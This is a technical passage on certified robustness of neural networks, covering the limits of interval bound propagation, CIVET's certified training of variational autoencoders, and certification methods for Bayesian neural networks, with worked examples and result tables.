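Wider networks can satisfy the condition more easily. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%. Adding depth stopped helping after seven layers. In deeper IBP-trained networks, certified accuracy fell even on the training images.

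### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

In principle, restricting networks to those that IBP can analyze excludes no continuous function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the true range of f on every box in the region. The construction cuts the range of f into thin slices and gives each slice a subnetwork that outputs 0 where f is well below the slice and 1 where f is well above it. The network adds the subnetworks' outputs with positive weights, so no terms cancel, and only slices that f reaches or crosses in the box add to the interval's width.

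The theorem sets no limit on the network's size and gives no way to train it. It also allows a fixed error, so it does not cover exact analysis. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) presents the first proofs that interval analysis is incomplete for neural networks, and describes the restriction to interval-analyzable networks as "severely limiting". One obstacle is any point where a function switches between decreasing and increasing, as |x| does at zero, because the function is not invertible around that point.

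Suppose that a ReLU network computes |x| exactly near zero. On a small interval from −r to r, IBP gives an upper bound of at least 2r for any choice of weights and depth, although |x| never exceeds r. To see why, for each neuron let a be the change in its value when x moves from 0 to r, and b the change when x moves from 0 to −r. The IBP interval around the neuron's value at 0 always extends at least a + b upward and at least −(a + b) downward. This is true of the input, where a + b = 0, and linear layers and ReLU both preserve it. At the output a + b = 2r, which gives the bound. A network that only approximates |x| to within 0.01 can still satisfy the universal theorem, because on such a small interval the permitted error is larger than |x| itself.

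More precise methods remove some of these limits. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), every convex, piecewise linear function of one input, such as |x|, has a network that common linear bounds can analyze exactly. With several inputs, some convex functions that never decrease have no such network, even for the most precise method that bounds each neuron separately.

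Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly, so they can keep relations like the one between h₁ and h₂. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proved that these methods are still inexact for some ReLU networks. They can become exact if the designer adds a polynomial number of specially chosen neurons to the network, or if the verifier splits the input region into convex pieces. Methods that bound one neuron at a time remain inexact even with added neurons.

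### A learned constraint in place of a built-in one

At large radii, interval training mostly replaces the built-in constraint with constraints imposed by training. The architecture lets the weights grow freely, but IBP and SABR networks trained at 8/255 both have nearly exact boxes, which require a particular sign structure in the weights. IBP can certify an image only if these boxes are also narrower than the score gap, which limits how fast the network's scores can change near that image.

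Interval training constrains the weights less at small radii. SABR's tightness of 0.182 at 2/255 leaves them much freer, and branch and bound makes up for the imprecise interval bounds. Training must still keep the share of unstable neurons low so that the verifier can finish. The best networks lose 9 to 12 points of clean accuracy at this radius, partly because they have to be easy to verify.

Interval training also enforces the learned constraint only around the training images. Every network built from standard feed-forward layers has some Lipschitz constant, as Brau and colleagues point out, but interval training neither sets this constant nor computes it. A 1-Lipschitz classifier gives a certified radius for any new image from a single run, whereas a network trained with SABR or MTL-IBP needs a separate verification for each image, which can take many minutes and may end without an answer.

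## CIVET: certified training of variational autoencoders without either restriction

A VAE's encoder and decoder are deterministic networks, so IBP can propagate a box through either one without restricting its layers. The obstacle is the random draw between them, because a Gaussian can produce any latent point, however unlikely, and no bounded box contains every code the decoder might receive. CIVET (Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training), which Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, uses a box that contains most of them. It doesn't limit any Lipschitz constant, and the encoder can learn a different variance for each input.

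### What the certificate bounds

The Lipschitz-VAE's certificate bounds the distance between the reconstructions of a clean input and its perturbed version. Xu and colleagues instead bound the error of a single output, measured against the correct one. In their image experiments, this error is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. For a chosen failure probability δ, the certificate is a number T such that, for every input within ε of x, the error is at most T with probability at least 1 − δ.

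The difference matters for blurry models. A decoder that always produces the same gray picture is perfectly robust by the first standard because its reconstructions never change, but it gets a poor certificate by the second because its error is large even without an attack.

A bound on the error also implies a bound on the distance between the clean and attacked reconstructions. Suppose a color image with 3,072 values has a certified mean squared error of 0.0055 at δ = 0.05. A reconstruction within this limit is at most √(3,072 × 0.0055) ≈ 4.1 from the image. If the clean and attacked reconstructions are both within the limit, they are at most 8.2 apart. For independent draws, the probability of this is at least 0.95², or about 90%.

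### From a box of inputs to a box of codes

The calculation starts with all inputs within an ℓ∞ distance ε of x. IBP pushes this box through the encoder and returns an interval for each entry of the mean and each standard deviation. Every Gaussian an attacker can produce has parameters inside these intervals.

CIVET then chooses a support set S, a region of latent space with probability at least 1 − δ under every one of those Gaussians. It propagates S through the decoder using IBP to bound the largest error that any code in S can produce.

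Xu and colleagues show in their first theorem that this largest error is a valid T. By the definition of S, the code drawn for any input x′ that the attacker is allowed to use lands in S with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the error is at most T, because T is the largest error on S. The error is therefore at most T with probability at least 1 − δ for every allowed x′. Codes outside S may also decode well, which can only raise this probability.

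The proof requires only that the decoder always give the same output for the same code, so it doesn't depend on Gaussians or boxes. It also holds for a region in any hidden layer of the decoder, but it doesn't specify how to choose S. The whole latent space is always a valid support set, but the decoder's largest error over all of it is useless as a bound. Finding the best S would take too much computation, so Xu and colleagues consider only boxes, which IBP can process directly.

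### The Gaussian that decides the box

In one latent dimension, suppose the mean can lie anywhere between μ₁ and μ₂ and the standard deviation is at most σ₂. Xu and colleagues extend the interval of means by ζ on both sides, giving the box from μ₁ − ζ to μ₂ + ζ. Each of the infinitely many possible Gaussians must have a probability of at least 1 − δ in this box, but checking one of them is enough.

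Widening a Gaussian whose center is inside the box pushes probability out at both ends, so the largest deviation is always the worst. For a given deviation, the box holds the most probability when the Gaussian's center is in the middle. As the center moves toward one end, more probability leaves there than enters at the other end, because a Gaussian is denser near its center. The worst means are therefore μ₁ and μ₂, and by symmetry they are equally bad. If the Gaussian with mean μ₂ and deviation σ₂ has enough probability in the box, all the others do too. This requires

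Φ(ζ/σ₂) + Φ((μ₂ − μ₁ + ζ)/σ₂) − 1 ≥ 1 − δ,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The left side grows with ζ, so a binary search finds the smallest value that works. If the search stops early, the algorithm returns its upper estimate, which makes the box slightly too large but still valid.

Xu and colleagues give an example with a mean between 0 and 1, a standard deviation between 1 and 2, and δ = 0.05. Here ζ = 3.54, since Φ(1.77) + Φ(2.27) − 1 = 0.962 + 0.988 − 1 = 0.95, and the box runs from −3.54 to 4.54. If the standard deviation were fixed at 1, ζ would be 1.68 and the box would run from −1.68 to 2.68, a little more than half as wide.

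Suppose a decoder computes 0.5 + 0.1z and the correct output is 0.55. On the larger box, its output ranges from 0.146 to 0.954, so the certified bound on the squared error is 0.163. On the smaller box, the bound is only 0.048. The higher bound reflects errors that actually occur, since with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the squared error exceeds 0.163 in 5% of draws.

The lower end of the deviation's interval does not affect the size of the box. A VAE with its deviation fixed at 2 would need the same box as one whose deviation varies between 1 and 2. Learning the variance therefore does not in itself require a larger box. Any increase in size depends on how far an attack can raise the deviation above its value for the clean input, or on how much IBP overestimates that increase.

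### Many latent dimensions

For any one input, a VAE draws its latent coordinates independently, so the probability that a code lies in a box is the product of the probabilities for each coordinate. In the 64-dimensional latent space that Xu and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, a box whose intervals each covered 95% would hold less than 4% of the codes. For the box to hold 95%, each interval must cover 0.95^(1/64), or about 99.92%. In the example above, this raises ζ from 3.54 to 6.40.

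After that, the intervals grow slowly with dimension. For a single Gaussian, they must extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean in one dimension, 3.35 in 64 dimensions and 4.66 in 16,384.

The shape of the box is more wasteful. In 64 dimensions, a ball of radius 9.15 standard deviations holds 95% of a Gaussian's probability, while the corners of the box are 26.8 standard deviations from the center. The bound on the decoder has to cover those corners, although codes almost never come near them. IBP also treats the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate as unrelated, so the box includes combinations that no input produces.

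Xu and colleagues acknowledge that shapes other than boxes could be more precise, and suggest zonotopes, whose sides need not line up with the axes. They also expect the method to extend to other families of distributions, but have worked out the box only for Gaussians.

### Training on three boxes

To train a VAE this way, Xu and colleagues compute three boxes for each input, with δ = 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, and bound the decoder's error on each. The smallest box gets a weight of 0.65, the probability it covers, and each larger box gets a weight of 0.15, the probability it adds.

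In the one-dimensional example, the three boxes extend 1.43, 2.14 and 3.54 beyond the interval of means, and the largest squared errors on them are 0.037, 0.070 and 0.163. The loss is

0.65 × 0.037 + 0.15 × 0.070 + 0.15 × 0.163 ≈ 0.059.

Training on the largest box alone would use 0.163. Training combines several boxes partly because the designer may not know at that stage which δ a user will want, and partly because a box's width grows much faster than the probability it covers. Going from three to four standard deviations makes the interval a third longer but raises its probability only from 99.73% to 99.99%. A longer interval also makes IBP overestimate the decoder's error more.

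The ends of each box depend on the encoder's output, so gradient descent can adjust both networks together. It can reduce the loss by making either network less sensitive to its input or by shrinking the standard deviations. Xu and colleagues add the ordinary VAE loss, whose Kullback–Leibler term opposes this shrinking. They do not report the standard deviations that their encoders learned, so it is unclear how much these varied in practice.

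CIVET increases the radius ε gradually, as other interval training does. The first 250 batches use only the ordinary loss. The next 250 add the CIVET loss while ε rises from zero to its full value.

### Results on wireless channels

A cellular base station with several antennas needs an estimate of how its signal changes on the way to each phone. In networks that use different frequencies for sending to and receiving from phones, the phone has to measure the incoming signal and send the result back, which takes up bandwidth. FIRE, an existing VAE for wireless networks, avoids this by using the channel from the phone to the base station to predict the channel in the other direction.

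Xu and colleagues reimplemented FIRE with seven linear layers in each half and 50 latent dimensions. They used 10,000 measurements from a 10-by-7-meter space and kept a fifth of the measurements for testing. They report accuracy as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where higher is better. At 10 dB the error has a tenth of the signal's energy, and at 20 dB it has a hundredth. The budget is the size of the perturbation as a percentage of the average channel amplitude, and all certificates use δ = 0.05.

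| Budget | Training | Clean (dB) | Under radio attack (dB) | Certified (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Ordinary | 17.79 | 15.35 | 4.12 |
| 15% | Adversarial | 17.81 | 7.18 | 6.89 |
| 15% | CIVET | 16.58 | 16.27 | 15.02 |
| 20% | Ordinary | 17.79 | 14.32 | 1.28 |
| 20% | Adversarial | 17.40 | 15.24 | 4.69 |
| 20% | CIVET | 16.34 | 15.98 | 14.61 |
| 25% | Ordinary | 17.79 | 10.16 | −2.35 |
| 25% | Adversarial | 17.40 | 14.09 | 3.17 |
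| 25% | CIVET | 15.82 | 15.43 | 13.88 |

The ordinary VAE's guarantee of −2.35 dB is worse than the 0 dB that predicting zero everywhere would give. At the same budget, CIVET guarantees an error of at most about 4.1% of the signal's energy. Without an attack, CIVET's error is 2.6% of that energy, compared with 1.7% for the ordinary VAE.

The attack results are much closer together than the certified ones. At 25%, CIVET is 1.3 dB ahead of adversarial training under attack but 10.7 dB ahead in certified performance. Some of the larger gap must come from loose bounds, because IBP gives very wide boxes for networks that were not trained with it. The adversarially trained network's 7.18 dB at the smallest budget is hard to explain, since the corresponding networks at 20% and 25% did about twice as well under stronger attacks.

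The radio attack, RAFA, is also weaker than the attacks the certificate covers. RAFA applies the same perturbation to every input, but the certificate holds even when each input gets a different one. Xu and colleagues suggest that training against the weaker kind of attack might give better accuracy.

### Results on images

For images, the encoder and decoder each had three convolutional layers and one linear layer, with 32 latent dimensions for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues ran two attacks: a latent-space attack, which here pushes the encoder's Gaussian as far as possible from the original one, and a maximum-damage attack. The table lists mean squared errors, so lower is better, and reports the more damaging of the two attacks.

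| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean | Stronger attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0386 | 0.0972 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
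| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0340 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 0.0167 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

With brightness from 0 to 1, an error of 0.0041 means values are typically off by 16 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.0062 means they are off by 20. A uniform mid-gray image never has an error above 0.25, so the ordinary VAE's certificate of 0.2098 is almost useless.

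The true worst-case error of each model lies between the values in the last two columns. For CIVET on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these are 0.0054 and 0.0055, so a better attack or a tighter proof could change them very little. At 8/255, the certificate is 23% above the attack result. For the ordinary VAE at that radius, the worst case could be anywhere from 0.0801 to 0.2098.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did better than CIVET under the maximum-damage attack at 8/255, with an error of 0.0093 against CIVET's 0.0124. But under the latent-space attack, its error was 0.0173 and CIVET's was 0.0087. Since an attacker can choose between attacks, the stronger one matters more, and judged by that one CIVET did better in all four settings. Oddly, the maximum-damage attack did less damage to the adversarially trained model than the latent-space attack did. The maximum-damage search may have stalled, which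 Ramanaik and colleagues found to be common in attacks on autoencoders.

### The comparison with Lipschitz-VAEs

Xu and colleagues also trained Lipschitz-VAEs with a fixed encoder variance. For MNIST, they followed the fully connected architecture of Barrett and colleagues, with ten latent dimensions. The CIVET model had the same layers but used ReLU activations instead of GroupSort. For CIFAR-10, they used their own convolutional architecture for both methods.

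| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Clean | Stronger attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0049 | 0.0211 | 0.0253 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0038 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0064 | 0.0409 | 0.0486 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIVET | 0.0043 | 0.0412 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0083 | 0.0096 | 0.0105 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
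| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Lipschitz-VAE | 0.0112 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

CIVET has the lower clean error in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 it also has the better worst case, and better verification could not reverse that result for these models. At 8/255, an attack on the Lipschitz-VAE caused an error of 0.0252, while CIVET's average error is certified to be at most 0.0153. At 2/255, CIVET's certified error is lower than the Lipschitz-VAE's error without any attack.

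On MNIST the two methods are nearly tied. The Lipschitz-VAE's certificate is slightly better at radius 0.3 and slightly worse at 0.1. At both radii, the two models' ranges between attack result and certificate overlap, so the table doesn't show which model does better in the worst case. The architecture made a much larger difference than the method. At radius 0.1, CIVET's certified error was 0.0230 with the fully connected network and 0.0089 with the convolutional one, which also had more latent dimensions.

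The test doesn't suit Lipschitz-VAEs, which Barrett and colleagues designed for ℓ2 guarantees. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on MNIST allows an ℓ2 change of up to 2.8. With Lipschitz constants of 5 for the encoder mean and the decoder, that change could move a reconstruction by 5 × 5 × 2.8 = 70. Two such images are at most 28 apart, so the Lipschitz certificate guarantees nothing at this radius. For both methods, Xu and colleagues instead used a probabilistic verifier by Berrada and colleagues, with IBP to bound the networks.

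Interval bounds become loose when passed through orthonormal layers, which preserve Euclidean length but not the width of a box. The smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is 41% wider than the square, and a random orthogonal matrix with 512 rows widens a box about 18-fold. The certificates for the Lipschitz-VAEs should therefore be very loose, yet at 8/255 the certified error is only 6% above the error an attack achieved. Xu and colleagues don't explain this. They also don't state which Lipschitz constants or fixed variance they chose, so a reader can't tell whether other choices would have done better.

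Uneven tuning may have affected the results. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues tried to remove this problem from comparisons of classifiers. Chance may also have affected the close results. Xu and colleagues report one figure per setting without error bars, and certified robustness can vary widely between networks that differ only in their random seed (*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, 2026). A 4% difference on MNIST is therefore too small to rank the methods.

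Even with perfect tuning, this comparison couldn't show how much either restriction hurts performance, because CIVET and the Lipschitz-VAE differ in their activation, treatment of the variance and loss. The Lipschitz-VAE trains on the ordinary VAE loss, which doesn't include the perturbation radius, whereas CIVET trains on the kind of bound that the table reports. CIVET's advantage could come mostly from this difference in loss.

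Two further experiments would separate the effects of the two restrictions. Training CIVET with a fixed standard deviation, which the box calculation already covers, would show what a learned variance contributes. Training a Lipschitz-VAE with a learned variance, which Barrett and colleagues' single-input certificate permits, would show how much the Lipschitz limits alone hurt performance. Xu and colleagues test only single-input certificates, so the fixed variance restricted the Lipschitz-VAE in their comparison without benefiting it.

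The table also leaves out the Lipschitz-VAE's main advantage, a guarantee that covers every input and is known before training. CIVET requires a separate calculation for each new input.

### Training time and variations

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CIVET took 296 minutes to train on one A100 graphics processor. An ordinary VAE took 45 minutes, adversarial training 68 and a Lipschitz-VAE 73. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the three passes through the decoder, one for each support set.

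With a single support set at δ = 0.05, training took only 86 minutes. The clean error rose from 0.0062 to 0.0075 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0219, but both stayed below the Lipschitz-VAE's 0.0112 and 0.0267. CIVET's longer training time therefore doesn't explain its lead on CIFAR-10.

Training on the single box gave a worse certificate, even though it directly targets the quantity evaluated at δ = 0.05. The likely reason is that large boxes regularize a VAE too heavily, as they do classifiers at small radii.

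The boxes can be made too small. On the wireless data at a 25% budget, Xu and colleagues varied the number of support sets from one to five and the spacing between their values of δ from 0.05 to 0.25. More sets and wider spacing both improved clean accuracy, but past a point they reduced certified accuracy. With five sets, the smallest box has δ = 0.65 and has to cover only 35% of the codes. Xu and colleagues suspect that such a box captures too little of the distribution to be a useful training target.

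Shrinking the input box worked better. The paper combined CIVET with SABR, the method that propagates a small box around an attacked input. The combined method runs a maximum-damage attack with nine tenths of the radius and then propagates a box with the remaining tenth, though the certificate still comes from the full box. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the clean error fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, while the certified error barely changed, from 0.0153 to 0.0151. The ordinary VAE's clean error is 0.0041, so this removed more than a third of the clean error that certified training had added.

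### Earlier and later certificates for VAEs

Before CIVET, Condessa and Kolter (2020) trained VAEs with IBP in *Provably robust deep generative models*, using ordinary convolutional layers and an encoder that learns both its mean and its deviation. Both studies used ℓ∞ perturbations and tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues do not cite this earlier work, and they overstate CIVET's novelty when they describe it as the first certified training algorithm for VAEs that imposes neither Lipschitz nor fixed-variance constraints.

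The two methods differ in how they handle the random draw. A VAE draws standard Gaussian noise n and computes the code μ + σn. Condessa and Kolter draw the noise first and then use intervals only for μ and σ. In the earlier example, with a mean between 0 and 1 and a deviation between 1 and 2, the noise value n = 1 gives codes between 1 and 3, and n = −1 gives codes between −2 and 0. These boxes each have width 2, compared with 8.08 for the CIVET box, because they have to cover only what the attacker can change, not the randomness.

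The narrower boxes support a different guarantee. Condessa and Kolter bound the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which averages over the noise. Since the ELBO is never higher than the log-probability that the model assigns to an input, their certificate guarantees that no perturbation within ε can make a normal input look too improbable. This helps when a VAE has to flag unusual inputs. The certificate doesn't limit how bad an individual reconstruction can be. The average over the noise also has no simple formula, so in practice it has to be estimated by sampling.

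On MNIST, an attack with ε = 0.1 lowered an ordinary VAE's ELBO from about −28 to −114 on a set of example digits. The ELBO of a VAE trained with the same ε fell only from −41 to −50. Over the whole test set, that model had an ELBO of −43.4 on clean images and a certified value of −54.5. CIFAR-10 was harder. Robust training at ε = 0.1 lowered the clean ELBO from −76 to −139, and the certified value was only −297. This ε is about three times the largest radius that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The images that the model generated from random codes also became blurry.

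CIVET adds a probabilistic limit on the error of individual outputs, which matters more when the output is used directly, as in channel estimation. Condessa and Kolter consider only attacks that make normal inputs look improbable. They leave attacks that make abnormal inputs look normal to future work, and CIVET doesn't address them either.

CIVET appears to have no direct successor so far. *RST* (2026) also certifies VAEs, on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of TinyImageNet, but it certifies that the latent code contains prescribed information. Its certificate uses the encoder mean, which is the same on every run, and doesn't involve the decoder, so it avoids the random sampling that CIVET's support sets were built to handle. The largest VAE certified with support sets still has 64 latent dimensions and reconstructs images of 32 × 32 pixels.

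## Bayesian networks: certification when the weights are random

A Bayesian neural network draws its weights at random, whereas a VAE draws a random code between its encoder and decoder. Training starts with a prior distribution over all the weights and updates it with the data to get the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the training labels well. Each draw from the posterior is an ordinary network, so different draws can give different outputs for the same input, and how much these outputs disagree indicates how uncertain the model is. To classify an input, a user typically draws several networks and averages their class probabilities.

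Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference fits a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces a finite list of weight samples. The certification methods below neither limit any Lipschitz constant nor need the variance to be fixed in advance. Their main difficulty is the number of random quantities. CIVET's largest VAE has 64 latent dimensions, while a Bayesian classifier for MNIST digits with one hidden layer of 512 neurons has 407,050 random weights.

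### Sampled and averaged predictions

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two guarantees. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output, such as the correct class, for every input within ε of a given input. Decision robustness means that the prediction averaged over the posterior is safe for every such input.

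Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the posterior contains three equally likely networks, and each fails at a different point within ε. No network is robust, so the probabilistic robustness is zero. But at least two of the three are right at every point. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, the average probability of the correct class is always at least 2/3, so the averaged prediction is robust. Conversely, suppose 60% of the networks are robust but give the correct one of two classes a probability of only 0.51, while the rest give it 0.01. The average is 0.31, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

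The guarantee a user needs depends on what the attacker knows. If the user draws one network and keeps it, an attacker can search for that network's weak points, so probabilistic robustness is the relevant measure. If the model draws new weights for every query, the attacker has to choose an input before the draw. The user then needs only that, for each input within ε, a random network is right with high probability (two thirds in the three-network example). CIVET's guarantee has this form, with latent codes in place of weights. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, argue for certifying the averaged prediction because that is what people use in practice.

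### Training with a worst-case likelihood

Bayesian training normally judges a set of weights by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the correct training labels. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the probability for each image with

λ × (probability of the correct class on the original image) + (1 − λ) × (its lowest probability within ε).

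Once the weights are drawn, the network is deterministic, so ordinary IBP gives a lower bound on the worst-case probability of the correct class. With λ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, a network that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and at least 0.4 everywhere within ε of it scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525. The posterior therefore shifts toward weights whose robustness IBP can prove. In the variational version, each training step updates both the mean and the variance of every weight.

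This robust likelihood doesn't sum to 1 over the labels, although the paper calls it a well-defined probability. For example, if the probability of one of two classes ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 within ε, the worst-case values for the two labels are 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. The method fits better into generalized Bayesian inference, which allows other losses in place of the likelihood. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses this framework to derive guarantees for performance on new data, but only for linear models.

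To certify an image, the 2021 method draws N networks and keeps them. For each network, IBP computes a lower bound on the probability of the correct class and upper bounds for the other classes. The certificate holds if the average lower bound exceeds every average upper bound. For example, with two classes and three networks whose lower bounds are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the correct class has an average probability of at least 0.6 and the other class at most 0.4. The prediction is certified even though the third network might misclassify the image by itself.

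This certificate has no failure probability, but it covers only the N networks in the list. Certifying a model that draws new weights for every prediction requires a statistical argument. For example, if the lower bound averages 0.6 over the posterior, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it averages 0.5 or less over 300 new draws is at most e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025.

Wicker and colleagues certified about 75% of MNIST test images and 73% of Fashion-MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and about 50% of CIFAR-10 images at 1/255. Adversarially trained Bayesian networks withstood attacks on around 80% of MNIST images, but none were certified. The results depended heavily on λ. For one variational method, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy on MNIST by about 50 percentage points.

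Deterministic networks do much better. In *CTBENCH*, plain IBP training certified about 98% of MNIST images at the same radius and 56% of CIFAR-10 images at twice the radius. Some of this difference must come from the architecture, since the Bayesian network for MNIST had a single hidden layer and the deterministic one had seven layers. For CIFAR-10, the main text and the supplement of the 2021 paper describe different networks, so it is unclear which one the 50% result came from.

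Robust training did improve the uncertainty estimates, which are the usual reason for choosing a Bayesian network. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the networks were more confident about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. Robust training reversed this for two of the three approximation methods tested.

### Adding up boxes of safe weights

A year earlier, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) had shown in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* how to bound probabilistic robustness after training. They call a set of weights safe if every network in it gives a safe output for every input within ε. Their algorithm draws weights from the posterior, builds a box around them, and propagates the box of inputs and the box of weights through the network. The only change to IBP is that the weights are now intervals too, so it bounds each product of a weight and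 an activation by the smallest and largest products of their endpoints. If all the possible outputs are safe, so is the whole box of weights. The algorithm then adds up the posterior probabilities of safe boxes that don't overlap.

As an example, the network w₂·ReLU(w₁x) takes inputs x between 0.9 and 1.1 and must output at least 0.5. Its two weights are independent Gaussians, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2.

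| Range of w₁ | Range of w₂ | Lowest output | Probability counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.576 | 0.683 × 0.683 = 0.466 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.864 | 0.157 × 0.683 = 0.107 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.864 | 0.683 × 0.157 = 0.107 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.288 | 0 |

A random network is therefore safe with probability at least 0.68. The true probability is about 0.95. Part of the gap comes from the last box, which contains many safe weights but adds nothing to the bound because it also contains unsafe ones.

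Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, widen each box until the check fails, so that it covers more probability. In the example, a box centered on (1, 1) can grow to cover 0.75 to 1.25 in both weights, which gives it a probability of 0.62. Their better variant uses the network's gradient to widen the box further in directions that don't lower the output. Larger weights raise the output here, so the box could run from 0.75 to 1.6 in both weights and have a probability of 0.80, more than the three safe boxes in the table combined.

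They also found an error in the published code for the 2020 method. The code added up each weight's coverage across all the boxes before multiplying across weights. Suppose one box covers the lower half of two weights' distributions and another covers the upper half of both. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so the total is 0.5, but the code would calculate a coverage of 1 for each weight and return 1. The MNIST figures in the 2020 paper are therefore unreliable. With the corrected code, the average certified probability for a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons was 10.0%. Growing the boxes along the gradient raised it to 37.3%.

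### Why many weights are a problem

As with CIVET's latent boxes, a box of fixed width contains less of the probability with every added dimension. A box that extends three standard deviations to each side contains only about 7% of the joint distribution of 1,000 weights. Adding more boxes barely helps, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. For the network with 407,050 weights, a single box must extend about 5.3 standard deviations to each side to contain 95% of the posterior.

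Boxes that wide make the bounds loose. The pixel values of an MNIST digit add up to about 100, so if each weight has a standard deviation of 0.001, the input to every hidden neuron can vary within the box by about 0.5 in either direction before any attack. With a standard deviation of 0.00001, the variation is about 0.005. Batten and colleagues report that the MNIST networks from the 2020 paper have standard deviations of about 0.00001. These networks are almost deterministic, which helps explain why verifiers can certify them at all.

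In 2023, Wicker and colleagues extended the boxes to averaged predictions. Suppose one box has probability 0.6 and guarantees the correct class a probability of at least 0.9, another has probability 0.3 and guarantees at least 0.7, and no box covers the remaining 0.1. If the uncovered weights count as 0, the averaged probability is at least 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. For an upper bound, the uncovered weights count as 1 instead. Such a bound can certify that a model is uncertain. For a meaningless traffic sign, they report that neither of two classes could reach a probability of 0.75 within an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Their largest network, a convolutional traffic-sign classifier, had 471,000 parameters.

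The paper also covers 40 small Bayesian networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Wicker and colleagues divided the input space into 1.8 million regions and report that 74.0% were certified safe, with a probabilistic robustness above 0.98. These figures don't fit the settings they describe. They used five weight boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of its centre. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, such a box holds at most 0.000004 of the posterior, and they say the networks have about 5,000 parameters, so five boxes can't add up to 0.98. A counting error like the one in the 2020 code could have inflated the totals, but Batten and colleagues report the error only for that code. HMC avoids the problem because it represents the posterior as a finite list of networks, which a verifier can check one by one.

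### The functional Lagrangian

Berrada and colleagues developed a verifier that computes an upper bound on an expected cost c, such as the averaged probability of a rival class minus that of the correct class. If the bound is zero or less for every input within ε, the rival class can't have a higher averaged probability than the correct class. The verifier doesn't need to cover the posterior with boxes of safe weights.

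Let x₁, …, x_K be the outputs of the network's layers. The verifier assigns a function λₖ to each layer, which works like a price on that layer's output. For any choice of these functions,

E[c(x_K)] = E[λ₁(x₁)] + E[λ₂(x₂) − λ₁(x₁)] + … + E[c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)],

because all the prices cancel. Each term on the right involves at most two neighboring layers. The verifier replaces each term with the largest value it can take for any input that the layer might receive, averaging only over that layer's own random weights. The sum of these maxima is a valid upper bound, and an optimizer adjusts the prices to lower it. This turns one large probabilistic problem into a series of small ones.

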